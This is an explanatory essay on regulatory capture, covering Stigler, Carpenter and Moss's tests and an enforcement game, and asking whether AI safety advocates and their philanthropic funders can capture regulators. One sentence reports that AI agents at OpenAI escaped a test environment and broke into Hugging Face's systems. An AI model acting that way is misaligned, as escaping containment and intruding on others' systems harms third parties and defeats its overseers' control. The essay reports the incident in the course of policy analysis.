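# Whether mission-driven and philanthropic advocates can capture regulators

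## What regulatory capture means and who is accused of it

Regulatory capture occurs when a group deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own narrower interest. The accused is usually the industry that a rule or agency constrains, such as railroads, banks or oil companies. Critics have also accused campaigners who have no regulated business, first environmental and health groups and more recently people who press for stricter rules on artificial intelligence (AI), along with the philanthropists who pay many of them. Whether the term fits such people depends partly on how it is defined and partly on the evidence.

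### Regulators and the groups that try to reach them

A regulator is a public body that a legislature has given authority over some private activity. In the United States, Congress passes a statute, and an agency writes the detailed rules, grants or refuses licences, inspects businesses and imposes penalties. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, decides which medicines companies may sell. Statutes leave many decisions to the agency, so a group that cares about the outcome can try to influence both the legislature and the agency.

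*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss, lists what groups can offer legislators: blocs of votes, campaign contributions, volunteer labour, networks, information and perhaps the promise of a future job. A bias written into the statute is very hard to correct later at the agency. At the agency itself, groups submit public comments on draft rules and supply technical information that the staff lack. Some threaten lawsuits or political trouble. Firms can also hire officials away, through the much-criticised "revolving door". Influence may also work without offers or threats, through cultural capture, in which officials adopt the outlook of people they identify with or admire.

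Most of these channels are open to campaign groups as well as firms. A campaign group is a mission-driven advocate, meaning that it presses for a policy out of conviction and has no regulated business of its own. It can file comments, sue, lend experts and see former staff go to work in government. It has no income from sales, so its money comes from philanthropic funders, which are foundations or wealthy donors that pay for advocacy, research or staff without buying a product.

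The money takes several forms. A foundation may make a large grant to one organisation, or announce a theme and invite applications. Arizona State University's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a notice to researchers, describes one such call for applications, worth $10–30 million, from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The call covered research, policy development, implementation and "field-building", which means drawing people into a subject and supporting their work on it. It did not cover building AI tools for particular health outcomes. Individual donors can also give to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, or to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some campaigning.

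### How the idea of capture developed

Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, dates the capture thesis to the years soon after the Second World War, but finds that earlier American reformers already knew private interests could corrupt public institutions. In 1787, James Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens who share some "impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of others or the lasting good of the community. Because it includes passion, his definition would cover a zealous campaigner as easily as a merchant, but most later writers on regulation considered only interest.

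Their favourite early example is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote in 1892 to Charles Perkins, a railroad president. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) five years earlier to restrain the railroads, and Perkins was thinking of seeking repeal of the law. Olney advised against it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. He advised Perkins "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Olney became attorney general the next year, and Gordon records in *Olney, Richard (1835–1917)* that one client kept paying him while he was in office.

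The letter is excellent evidence of an intention to use a regulator, but weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and no information about what the commission did.

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that an agency survives only while its political support outweighs its political opposition, so it must keep looking for supporters. Until the First World War, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) found them among farmers and commercial shippers who had suffered from high and discriminatory rates, and who had presidents and an indignant public behind them. That support weakened once the worst abuses had ended. Shippers lost interest, and farmers lost political weight as people moved to the cities. The railroads, meanwhile, decided to live with regulation, and the commission turned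 to railroad management for backing. By the middle of the century, the railroads were praising the commission lavishly but losing business to trucks and aircraft. Huntington thought the commission was wasting away because it had tied itself to a declining industry.

The ICC depended on an outside group in both periods. Huntington considers the commission healthy in the years when it relied on farmers and shippers, who also had money at stake in freight rates. So dependence on an outside group cannot by itself count as capture.

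The political scientist Marver Bernstein (1955) devoted a chapter of *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* to the general "life cycle" of regulatory commissions. Later writers took from the book the idea that an agency begins by protecting the public and drifts toward the industry's point of view.

The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves industry from the start. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry", which bids for it with votes and money, and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard citation for capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. Readers have paid little attention to a parenthesis near the beginning, where Stigler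 describes the problem as discovering when "an industry (or other group of like-minded people)" can use the state for its own purposes. The rest of the article is about industries and occupations.

### Carpenter and Moss's definition

By the time of the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators were finding capture almost everywhere, usually without much proof. Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition to check this habit. They define regulatory capture as a result or process in which regulation, in law or application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public ..." and toward what the regulated industry wants, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision does not qualify. Because the definition covers both legislatures and agencies, a group can in principle capture regulation without ever meeting a regulator.

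The hardest part of defining capture is defining the public interest. Some people measure it by what democratic majorities or their representatives repeatedly choose over time, while others would use welfare economics to add up costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss choose neither, and require only that anyone who alleges capture set out a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. In a post for the website ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one practical measure, the purpose of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That measure works when an agency departs from its instructions, but it is little use when the complaint is about the statute itself, because a group that had shaped the law would also have shaped the standard for judging it.

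The second element is intent and action by the industry. It is not capture when an industry benefits from a regulation by coincidence, official error, or slow bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard may miss some real cases, and they prefer that risk because they think false diagnosis is far more common.

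Carpenter and Moss's definition refers to the regulated industry, but in footnote 25 of the same chapter they write that other special interests can also capture a regulation. Their examples are labour unions or "certain activists" who might value goods such as safety or the environment more than the public at large does. They use the term "regulated industry", they write, "not as a necessary condition of capture but rather as a convenient shorthand".

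The main text is more cautious than the footnote. It says that one could "in principle" replace the word "industry" with "interest", and its example is again unions, which are also regulated and might bend rules to their own ends. Activists, whom no agency regulates, appear only in the footnote. The authors add that industry has a special position in regulation, and their book is almost entirely about business. The book therefore leaves room to ask whether advocates can capture regulators, but it offers very little evidence on whether they do.

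The footnote also changes what a critic has to show. A railroad may want higher freight rates, which its customers do not want at all. Activists and the public usually want the same thing in different amounts, since nearly everyone favours safe medicines and clean air. Capture by activists in the footnote's sense would mean a rule that requires more safety than the public would choose if it knew the trade-offs. To establish that, a critic needs some estimate of how much safety the public wants. Showing that the rule is stricter than the industry would like is not enough.

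### The three tests

Carpenter and Moss turn the definition into three standards of proof. Someone who claims that capture has occurred should:

- provide a defeasible model of the public interest;
- show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the special interest;
- show that the special interest acted, with intent, in pursuit of the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

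Very few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now defunct agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes, comes closest. It let in no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Even so, they call proof of the airlines' part in the policy "elusive". In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify.

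Accusers most often skip the third test and offer a motive instead, but nearly everyone a rule affects has a motive to change it. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a murder inquiry. Neighbours hear a father and son quarrel bitterly, and some days later somebody kills the father. Detectives should talk to the son, but the quarrel alone would not justify a conviction.

Showing that a group benefits from a regulation doesn't prove capture either. Every regulation moves money or advantage from some people to others, so an investigator can always find winners. In one well-known mistake of this kind, scholars attributed the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band to existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, report that a search of the historical record turned up essentially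 no evidence for this. Listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision, because new frequencies threatened to make existing radios obsolete. According to Wallach, some broadcasters were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that several generations of research have found that agency decisions correlate with what industry wanted. Few of those studies could distinguish capture from ordinary representation, or from cases in which industry and the public wanted the same thing.

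The same caution about inferring capture applies to advocates as much as to firms. If an agency adopts a rule that a campaign group lobbied for, the group may have captured the agency. But the officials may also have found the argument convincing, or voters may have just elected a government that already agreed.

Campaigners publish their demands, whereas a company seldom announces that it hopes to weaken a safety rule, so it is rarely in doubt that advocates intended a given change. Whether they meant any harm is harder to settle. Carpenter and Moss write at one point that there can be no capture unless the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. Read strictly, this would exclude every sincere campaigner, because they believe they are serving the public interest. The third test requires only intent "in pursuit of this policy shift", and a group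 can intend a shift while being wrong about whether it is good for people. This looser reading seems more workable, because plenty of executives honestly believe that what helps their company helps the country, and if sincerity were a defence it would clear them too.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture comes in degrees. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a fresh start under a new policy and agency. In weak capture, a special interest has reduced a regulation's benefits, but the public still gains from having it.

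Moss and Carpenter put the distinction into a simple formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the harm that capture does, either by lowering the benefits or by adding to the costs. Let *η* (eta) be the smallest net gain that makes regulating worthwhile. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* is at least *η*. Capture is strong when it reverses that verdict:

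*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

The line between weak and strong capture lies at *C* = *B* − (*η* + *K*). Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and needs a net gain of at least 10 to be justified. The line is then at 30. Capture that does harm of 20 leaves a net gain of 20, so it is weak and the rule is still worth keeping. Capture that does harm of 35 leaves a net gain of only 5, so it is strong.

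The formula measures harm to the public, not how fully the special interest got its way. An industry might write nearly all of a rule that still does some good, while a small distortion might make a barely worthwhile rule harmful. Carpenter blurs this distinction in the ProMarket post, where strong capture means that industry in effect designs and carries out the policy. The formula is the better guide to what a government should do, since only strong capture in the sense of net harm justifies scrapping a regulation. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such cases are rare and that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, have some weak capture.

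The same calculation applies when the captor is an advocate, but the harm usually arises differently. Firms tend to lower *B*, by weakening protection, or to raise prices by shutting out rivals. An advocate who asks for too much protection mostly raises *K*. For example, a captured regulator might adopt drug-safety rules so strict that useful medicines reach patients years late. Those rules might well prevent more injuries than the milder ones they replaced and still leave patients worse off overall.

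Corrosive capture is the weakening of rules or their enforcement below what the law intended or the public interest requires. Carpenter and Moss introduced the term because older theorists had worried almost entirely about regulation that established firms use to keep competitors out. Recent complaints, however, are mostly about regulators who do too little. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. Industries gain from weaker rules and enforcement by avoiding costs.

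Advocates of stricter rules want the opposite of corrosion. They do not fit the older picture either, because they have no sales to protect and collect no rent, which is income that a firm gains from a rule or privilege and would not earn in open competition. Capture by such advocates would be a third pattern, in which rules are too strict but the captor makes no profit. Large companies could still collect rent if they can afford to comply and smaller ones cannot. Mission-driven advocates can also oppose regulation. One example is a think tank that campaigns against environmental rules because it believes in free markets. If it succeeded against the public interest, the result would be corrosive capture.

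The remedy depends on the pattern. Where strong capture lets firms use a rule to exclude rivals, abolishing the rule may be the cure. After strong corrosive capture, Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the agency with one that regulates properly. If advocates had pushed a rule too far, the natural response would be to loosen or narrow it.

Whether a decision counts as capture also depends on who made it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts by itself, because voters have had repeated chances to object. The same reasoning should apply to new rules. A safety law passed after an open campaign is harder to call captured than a rule made by little-known officials stretching their authority.

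Using this framework against advocates is also complicated because some of its safeguards rely on outside voices to offset the industry's. The safeguards that Moss and Carpenter collect from their contributors include consumer programmes with ties to regulators and the cultivation of "diverse and independent experts". Philanthropists describe the groups they fund in much the same way, and the dispute is over whether those groups are independent and whom they represent.

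### AI safety advocates and their funders

AI safety advocates want governments and companies to guard against serious harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. They include academics, nonprofit researchers, campaigners and many employees of AI companies. They have recently become a force in American elections. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 cycle. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million in the middle of the year. Several donors told Curi they gave because they feared industry spending would frighten candidates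 into silence.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and it has been a main source of money and staff for AI safety work. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Some members came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, because they thought the technology both very promising and very dangerous. In a 2024 survey from the movement's own online forum, about 70% of members leaned left and the average age was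 32. The movement therefore includes both critics and employees of the AI industry, and its accusers cite both facts.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder discussed here. It began as GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in November 2025. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), it has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI is only one of its causes, and about half of the $2 billion it expected to give away in 2026 was for global health charities. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, and Curi describes close ties between the foundation and top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, has responded that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

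Coefficient Giving's grants can go to groups that do work close to a regulator's. In November 2025 it awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The following July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. TNW reports that OpenAI called in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Berger defends funding such work by arguing that government will not move as fast and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. A critic can reply that this lets a private foundation that no voter chose help decide who inspects the industry.

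In the autumn of 2026, conservative writers and Trump administration officials accused these people of forming one network and using it to take over AI policy. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the partisan advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use government ties, industry allies and media pressure to make themselves the overseers of AI. Wang's student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), alleges a premeditated effort by political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

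Even where critics can prove coordination and motive, they would meet only part of the third test. The other two tests require a standard of what the public needs or wants and a policy that moved away from that standard.

### Four views of the accusation

Some people reject the charge by definition, because they hold that only regulated firms can capture regulators. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses the term for "the subversion of regulatory agencies by the firms they regulate". On this view, advocates whom the agency does not regulate may be mistaken or have too much influence, but what they do should not be called capture.

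Others argue that ideological groups can also capture regulators, even when they have no money at stake. This view builds on the possibility that Carpenter and Moss left open in their footnote. Its supporters are concerned with the effect on the public, and a rule that puts a small group's convictions ahead of everyone else's interests can do as much damage as one that serves a cartel.

A more sceptical camp holds that "capture" is mostly a hostile name for ordinary influence. Wallach writes that the term "allows accusations of bad faith to be dressed up as value-neutral scientific evaluations". Wallach had claims about business in mind, but the complaint applies equally to claims about activists. Unlike the other two camps, these sceptics doubt that anyone can separate capture from successful persuasion without first assuming an answer to the policy question in dispute.

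The remaining view accepts that firms are the main capture threat and holds that safety philanthropy is one of the tools they use. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Financial interests may be drawing them closer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) notes that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and suspects that much of the personal wealth of Moskovitz and other safety funders depends on AI. Williams disputes the conservative critics' factual claim that the movement is strangling the industry, and sees the movement as dependent on it.

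## The view that only regulated firms capture regulators

People who reserve the word "capture" for regulated firms usually point to a combination of advantages that other groups rarely have. A firm can gain a great deal from a single rule, has information its regulator needs, deals with the same officials for years and can hire them later. Campaigners may have some of these advantages, but they earn no profit from winning. On this view, using one word for both would hide an important difference and might discredit the groups best placed to resist the firms.

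### Why firms tend to win

Stigler's argument begins with the state's power to coerce, which no private body shares. An industry may want the state to pay it a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter makers wanted to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler expects a powerful industry to prefer limits on new competitors over cash, because it would have to share the cash with every newcomer. His example is the American quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year and produced a rent that existing refiners could keep. He writes that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that new refiners would have claimed part of it.

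The losers from such a rule seldom resist, because each loses so little. Suppose a rule moves $200 million a year from 100 million customers to four firms. Each firm gains $50 million and each customer loses $2, which is less than the time needed to find out about the rule is worth to the customer. Customers also can't vote on the rule by itself. They elect a representative who decides hundreds of questions, and Stigler points out that a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies without winning many grateful voters.

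The economist Mancur Olson's *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry on the theory he had published in 1965, explains why customers do not simply band together. The collective action problem is that everyone in a group benefits when the group gets its way, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to let others pay. If an industry has two equal firms, each receives half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, so lobbying may well be worthwhile. With ten firms the share is a tenth, and with a million people it is a millionth. Large groups can still organise if they have "selective incentives", which reward members who contribute or penalise those who don't. Unions can make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer journals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly have nothing comparable. According to ProMarket (2021),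 Stigler concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers will organise more successfully than their customers.

Stigler's own evidence is mixed. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could compete with the train. His other test, on when states began licensing occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave much weaker results, and more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. He also admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of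 how groups behave. A later assessment on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Firms also know more about their business than their regulators do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI companies exploit this. One expert interviewed for the paper noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, although developers at the time normally released such data. An agency that cannot examine a system itself has to rely on the company's account or find outsiders who can check it.

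Repeated contact between a firm and its regulator can encourage both cooperation and corruption. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, discuss a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that agencies that regulated only a few firms in one industry, sent the same inspectors each time and employed many people from that industry were more likely to cooperate with companies than to prosecute them. Cooperation can help both sides find cheaper ways to meet a rule's purpose. But long acquaintance lets an official and a company find out, slowly and at little risk, whether the other would keep a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this with police work, where corruption is more common in squads that deal regularly with illegal gambling than among officers who investigate murders. Agencies traditionally rotate their staff to reduce this risk, but rotation also makes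 honest cooperation harder.

Later jobs give officials a reason to stay on good terms with an industry. Stigler conjectured that legislative leaders collect much of their reward outside politics. He thought so many politicians were lawyers because any company can send work to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official and critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much such moves had mattered in AI policy so far.

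### An industry-only definition applied to AI

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, if campaigners alone persuaded a government to adopt a harmful rule, the result would be a policy failure but not capture.

Researchers interviewed experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024 for a study at RAND, a research organisation. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study. The researchers chose people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. One session was with grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation. The sample therefore leans toward people who watch the industry from outside, some of whom compete with it for officials' attention.

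The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels for influencing policy and asked which ones AI companies were using. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts considered each channel important.

| Channel | How companies use it | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying officials in meetings and at events | 13 |
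| Academic capture | Shaping research with money, computing power or posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or publicising favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events and social ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
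| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts worried about corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, and one of them thought such barriers hardly matter when training a single model costs billions of dollars. Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in American AI policy.

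The experts agreed much less about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals, including transparency, fairness, innovation, privacy, national competitiveness and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Some of these goals conflict. A rule requiring slower releases might prevent harm but reduce innovation, and the experts would presumably disagree about whether it served the public. Defining capture as something only industry can do settles who can be accused of it, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of defining the public interest.

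Wei and colleagues also give no argument for leaving advocates out. They report a consensus in the social sciences that capture requires industry influence, and they adopt it. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that "other special interests can also exert policy influence in ways distinct from industry". Their only example is a 2023 paper on the AI safety community. Several channels in their table are open to that community and its funders, since a foundation can pay for research or help set an agenda just as a company can.

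### Who sways American rulemaking

The case for focusing on firms would be stronger if firms had more influence than other groups. Researchers have studied whether they do mostly through "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone and then issues a final version.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from business influenced the final rules and that comments from others did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that favours stronger regulation, firms supplied 57% of the comments in this research and public-interest groups supplied 6%.

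The imbalance is greater for some technical rules. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. The Center for American Progress reports that industry filed 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* adds that firms wrote nearly all the detailed comments, which an agency must answer for the rule to survive in court. Firms also dominated the informal meetings with officials. A group with the resources to send only a short, general letter may have little effect despite its right to take part.

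Haeder and Yackee later looked beyond written comments to lobbying at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews draft rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* interprets their results as a sign that the office is more receptive to industry than to public-interest groups, especially when industry's case goes unopposed. The centre, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, attributes this to a bias against regulation within the office. If so, Carpenter and Moss's third test becomes harder to meet, because officials may have held these views before any company lobbied them.

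Members of Congress also lobby agencies, and Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more legislators. Public-interest coalitions run most of the mass letter and petition campaigns aimed at agencies, but legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. On this evidence, large numbers of public comments don't make up for having fewer allies in Congress.

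Some findings give less support to the idea that business always wins. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported finding that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, particularly when a coalition brings together different kinds of organisation. Scheffler's *Failure to Capture* argues that the research offers little guidance on how often companies get the regulation they want. Evidence that a group had some influence over a rule's wording does not show how much control it had over the rule.

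Industry has supplied most of the lobbyists in AI policy. Wei and colleagues cite a count that found the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. One of their experts said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with the industry. Both figures predate the safety groups' spending on the 2026 American elections, which a count of lobbyists would not include. The figures support the view that firms had much more routine access in 2023, but we can't tell from them whether the gap has since narrowed.

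### Advocates as a remedy for capture

If firms are the source of capture, then strengthening advocates should help prevent it. Ayres and Braithwaite build on this idea by proposing "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group to the usual dealings between agency and firm. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, join negotiations with the firm, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

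Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the closing meeting and receives the report. If the inspector overlooks a dangerous machine, the representative can take legal action directly. Most Australian states had recently adopted similar reforms.

Ayres and Braithwaite do not require the group to be free of private interests. They would let a union protect its own members, and they suggest that an association of car rental firms might be well suited to defend the quality of cars. They care about whether the group can effectively contest what the agency and the firm agree on. They intend tripartism mainly for carrying out laws a legislature has already passed, and say that writing rules would need wider participation.

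#### The enforcement game

Ayres and Braithwaite use a game to explain how capture works, building on a model by the political scientist John Scholz. The firm chooses whether to comply with the purpose of a rule or to cheat. The agency chooses whether to be lenient about technical breaches or to punish the firm by enforcing every detail. In Scholz's example, a factory cuts sulphur pollution by its own inexpensive method, and the agency then insists that it install the legally required equipment as well. The air becomes even cleaner, but the factory has to pay for the equipment despite having cooperated.

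The model uses letters for the payoffs. With 4 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, it looks like this:

| | Agency is lenient | Agency punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | agency 3, firm 3 | agency 4, firm 0 |
| Firm cheats | agency 0, firm 4 | agency 2, firm 2 |

In a single round, the agency does better by punishing and the firm does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ends up with 2 although both could have had 3. Cooperation can develop if the two expect to meet again many times, since each can then answer a defection with one of its own.

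Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a change in what the agency cares about. A captured agency gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. A formula in *Tripartism* (1991), the article version of their chapter, then gives the agency's gain from punishing. If the firm has complied, punishment raises the agency's own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the firm's from 3 to 0:

(1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × (−3) = 1 − 4*a*

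If the firm has cheated, punishment raises the agency's payoff from 0 to 2 and lowers the firm's from 4 to 2:

(1 − *a*) × 2 + *a* × (−2) = 2 − 4*a*

When *a* is below 0.25, both results are positive and the agency punishes everyone. A firm that expects this will cheat, because it gets 2 by cheating and 0 by complying. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the agency spares a firm that complies but still punishes one that cheats. The firm then complies, because it gets 3 by complying and only 2 by cheating. Above 0.5, the agency also spares a firm that cheats, so the firm cheats and gets 4.

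A moderate concern for the firm therefore leaves both sides better off than no concern would. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", but it would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because it does not turn regulation away from the public interest. Ayres and Braithwaite use "inefficient capture" for a shift from mutual cooperation to an agency that tolerates cheating. When the shift starts from mutual defection, they call it "zero-sum capture", since the firm gains at the expense of everyone else and, with these payoffs, the total stays at 4.

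#### If the firm buys the advocates too

A firm might try to capture the public-interest group as well as the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that this quickly becomes expensive, because any one group can sue, so the firm has to capture all of them. Breaking out of mutual cooperation raises the firm's payoff from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. If capturing each body costs 0.4, capturing the agency alone is profitable, but capturing the agency and two groups would cost 1.2, more than the firm could gain.

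Ayres and Braithwaite also want the groups to be "contestable", meaning that rivals can replace any group or leader that betrays the cause. Members need to know what deals their representatives make, and the state should be ready to move its support to another group. Some activists would refuse every offer anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate.

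The article version records a disagreement on this point. Ross Cheit, who studied safety standards, held that what matters is who actually participates, "not who theoretically could". A possible rival does little good if it lacks the money or expertise to take over. The article also mentions criticism that negotiated rulemaking at the EPA is a "closed shop", in which the groups chosen to take part can shut out the rest.

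#### If the advocates are over-zealous

Ayres and Braithwaite call zealous groups their major concern about tripartism. Campaigns may attract combative people, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Such a group might press for punishment even when the firm has complied.

The same arithmetic can illustrate what would happen if an agency gave weight to an advocate instead of the firm, though this is not a result from Ayres and Braithwaite. If the advocate gains 1 whenever the agency punishes a firm, whether or not the firm has complied, the agency's gain from punishing a complier is (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 1, which is always 1. The agency therefore punishes compliers whatever weight the advocate has, and firms have no reason to comply.

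Suppose the advocate still gains 1 when the agency punishes a cheat but loses 3 when it punishes a complier, perhaps because unfair punishment discourages other firms from cooperating. The agency's gain from punishing a complier becomes (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × (−3), or 1 − 4*a*. The agency spares compliers once *a* exceeds 0.25, but it still punishes cheats at any weight.

| Whose payoff the agency weighs | Gain from punishing a complier | Gain from punishing a cheat | When it treats both correctly |
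|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 1 − 4*a* | 2 − 4*a* | *a* between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| An advocate who likes any punishment (illustration) | 1 | 2 − *a* | Never |
| An advocate who opposes unfair punishment (illustration) | 1 − 4*a* | 2 − *a* | *a* above 0.25 |

An advocate of the second kind is safer than the firm, since the agency would not tolerate cheating even if it deferred to that advocate completely. But the zealous advocate keeps the firm and the agency in mutual defection, where each gets a payoff of 2, even though the advocate receives no money from anyone. In this small model, the outcome depends on what the influential party wants, not on whether the agency regulates that party.

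Ayres and Braithwaite think that tripartism would itself reduce zealotry. Groups without access can offer their members only symbolic victories, so they have reason to be loud. They also cannot tell which firms are complying, and when they have to guess, they press for punishment every time. A group with access and full information can tell honest firms from cheats and show its members practical results. If it still wants to punish a company that has complied, it must persuade a judge against the evidence of both the company and the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the national trade union bodies of Australia and Sweden as powerful groups that usually preferred cooperation to confrontation.

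Ayres and Braithwaite also argue from a simple bargaining example. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 100, the agency asks for 100, the firm asks for 80, and they settle on the average, 90. If an advocacy group joins and asks for 120, the average of the three returns to 100. The group would have to ask for more than 150 to move the result further from the legal standard than it was without the group. Ayres and Braithwaite consider such extreme demands implausible, and doubt that advocates would match industry's power anyway. The argument depends on a standard that democratic politics has already fixed, so it does not cover a group that is trying to raise the standard from 100 to 150, which is closer to what AI safety advocates do when they press for new laws.

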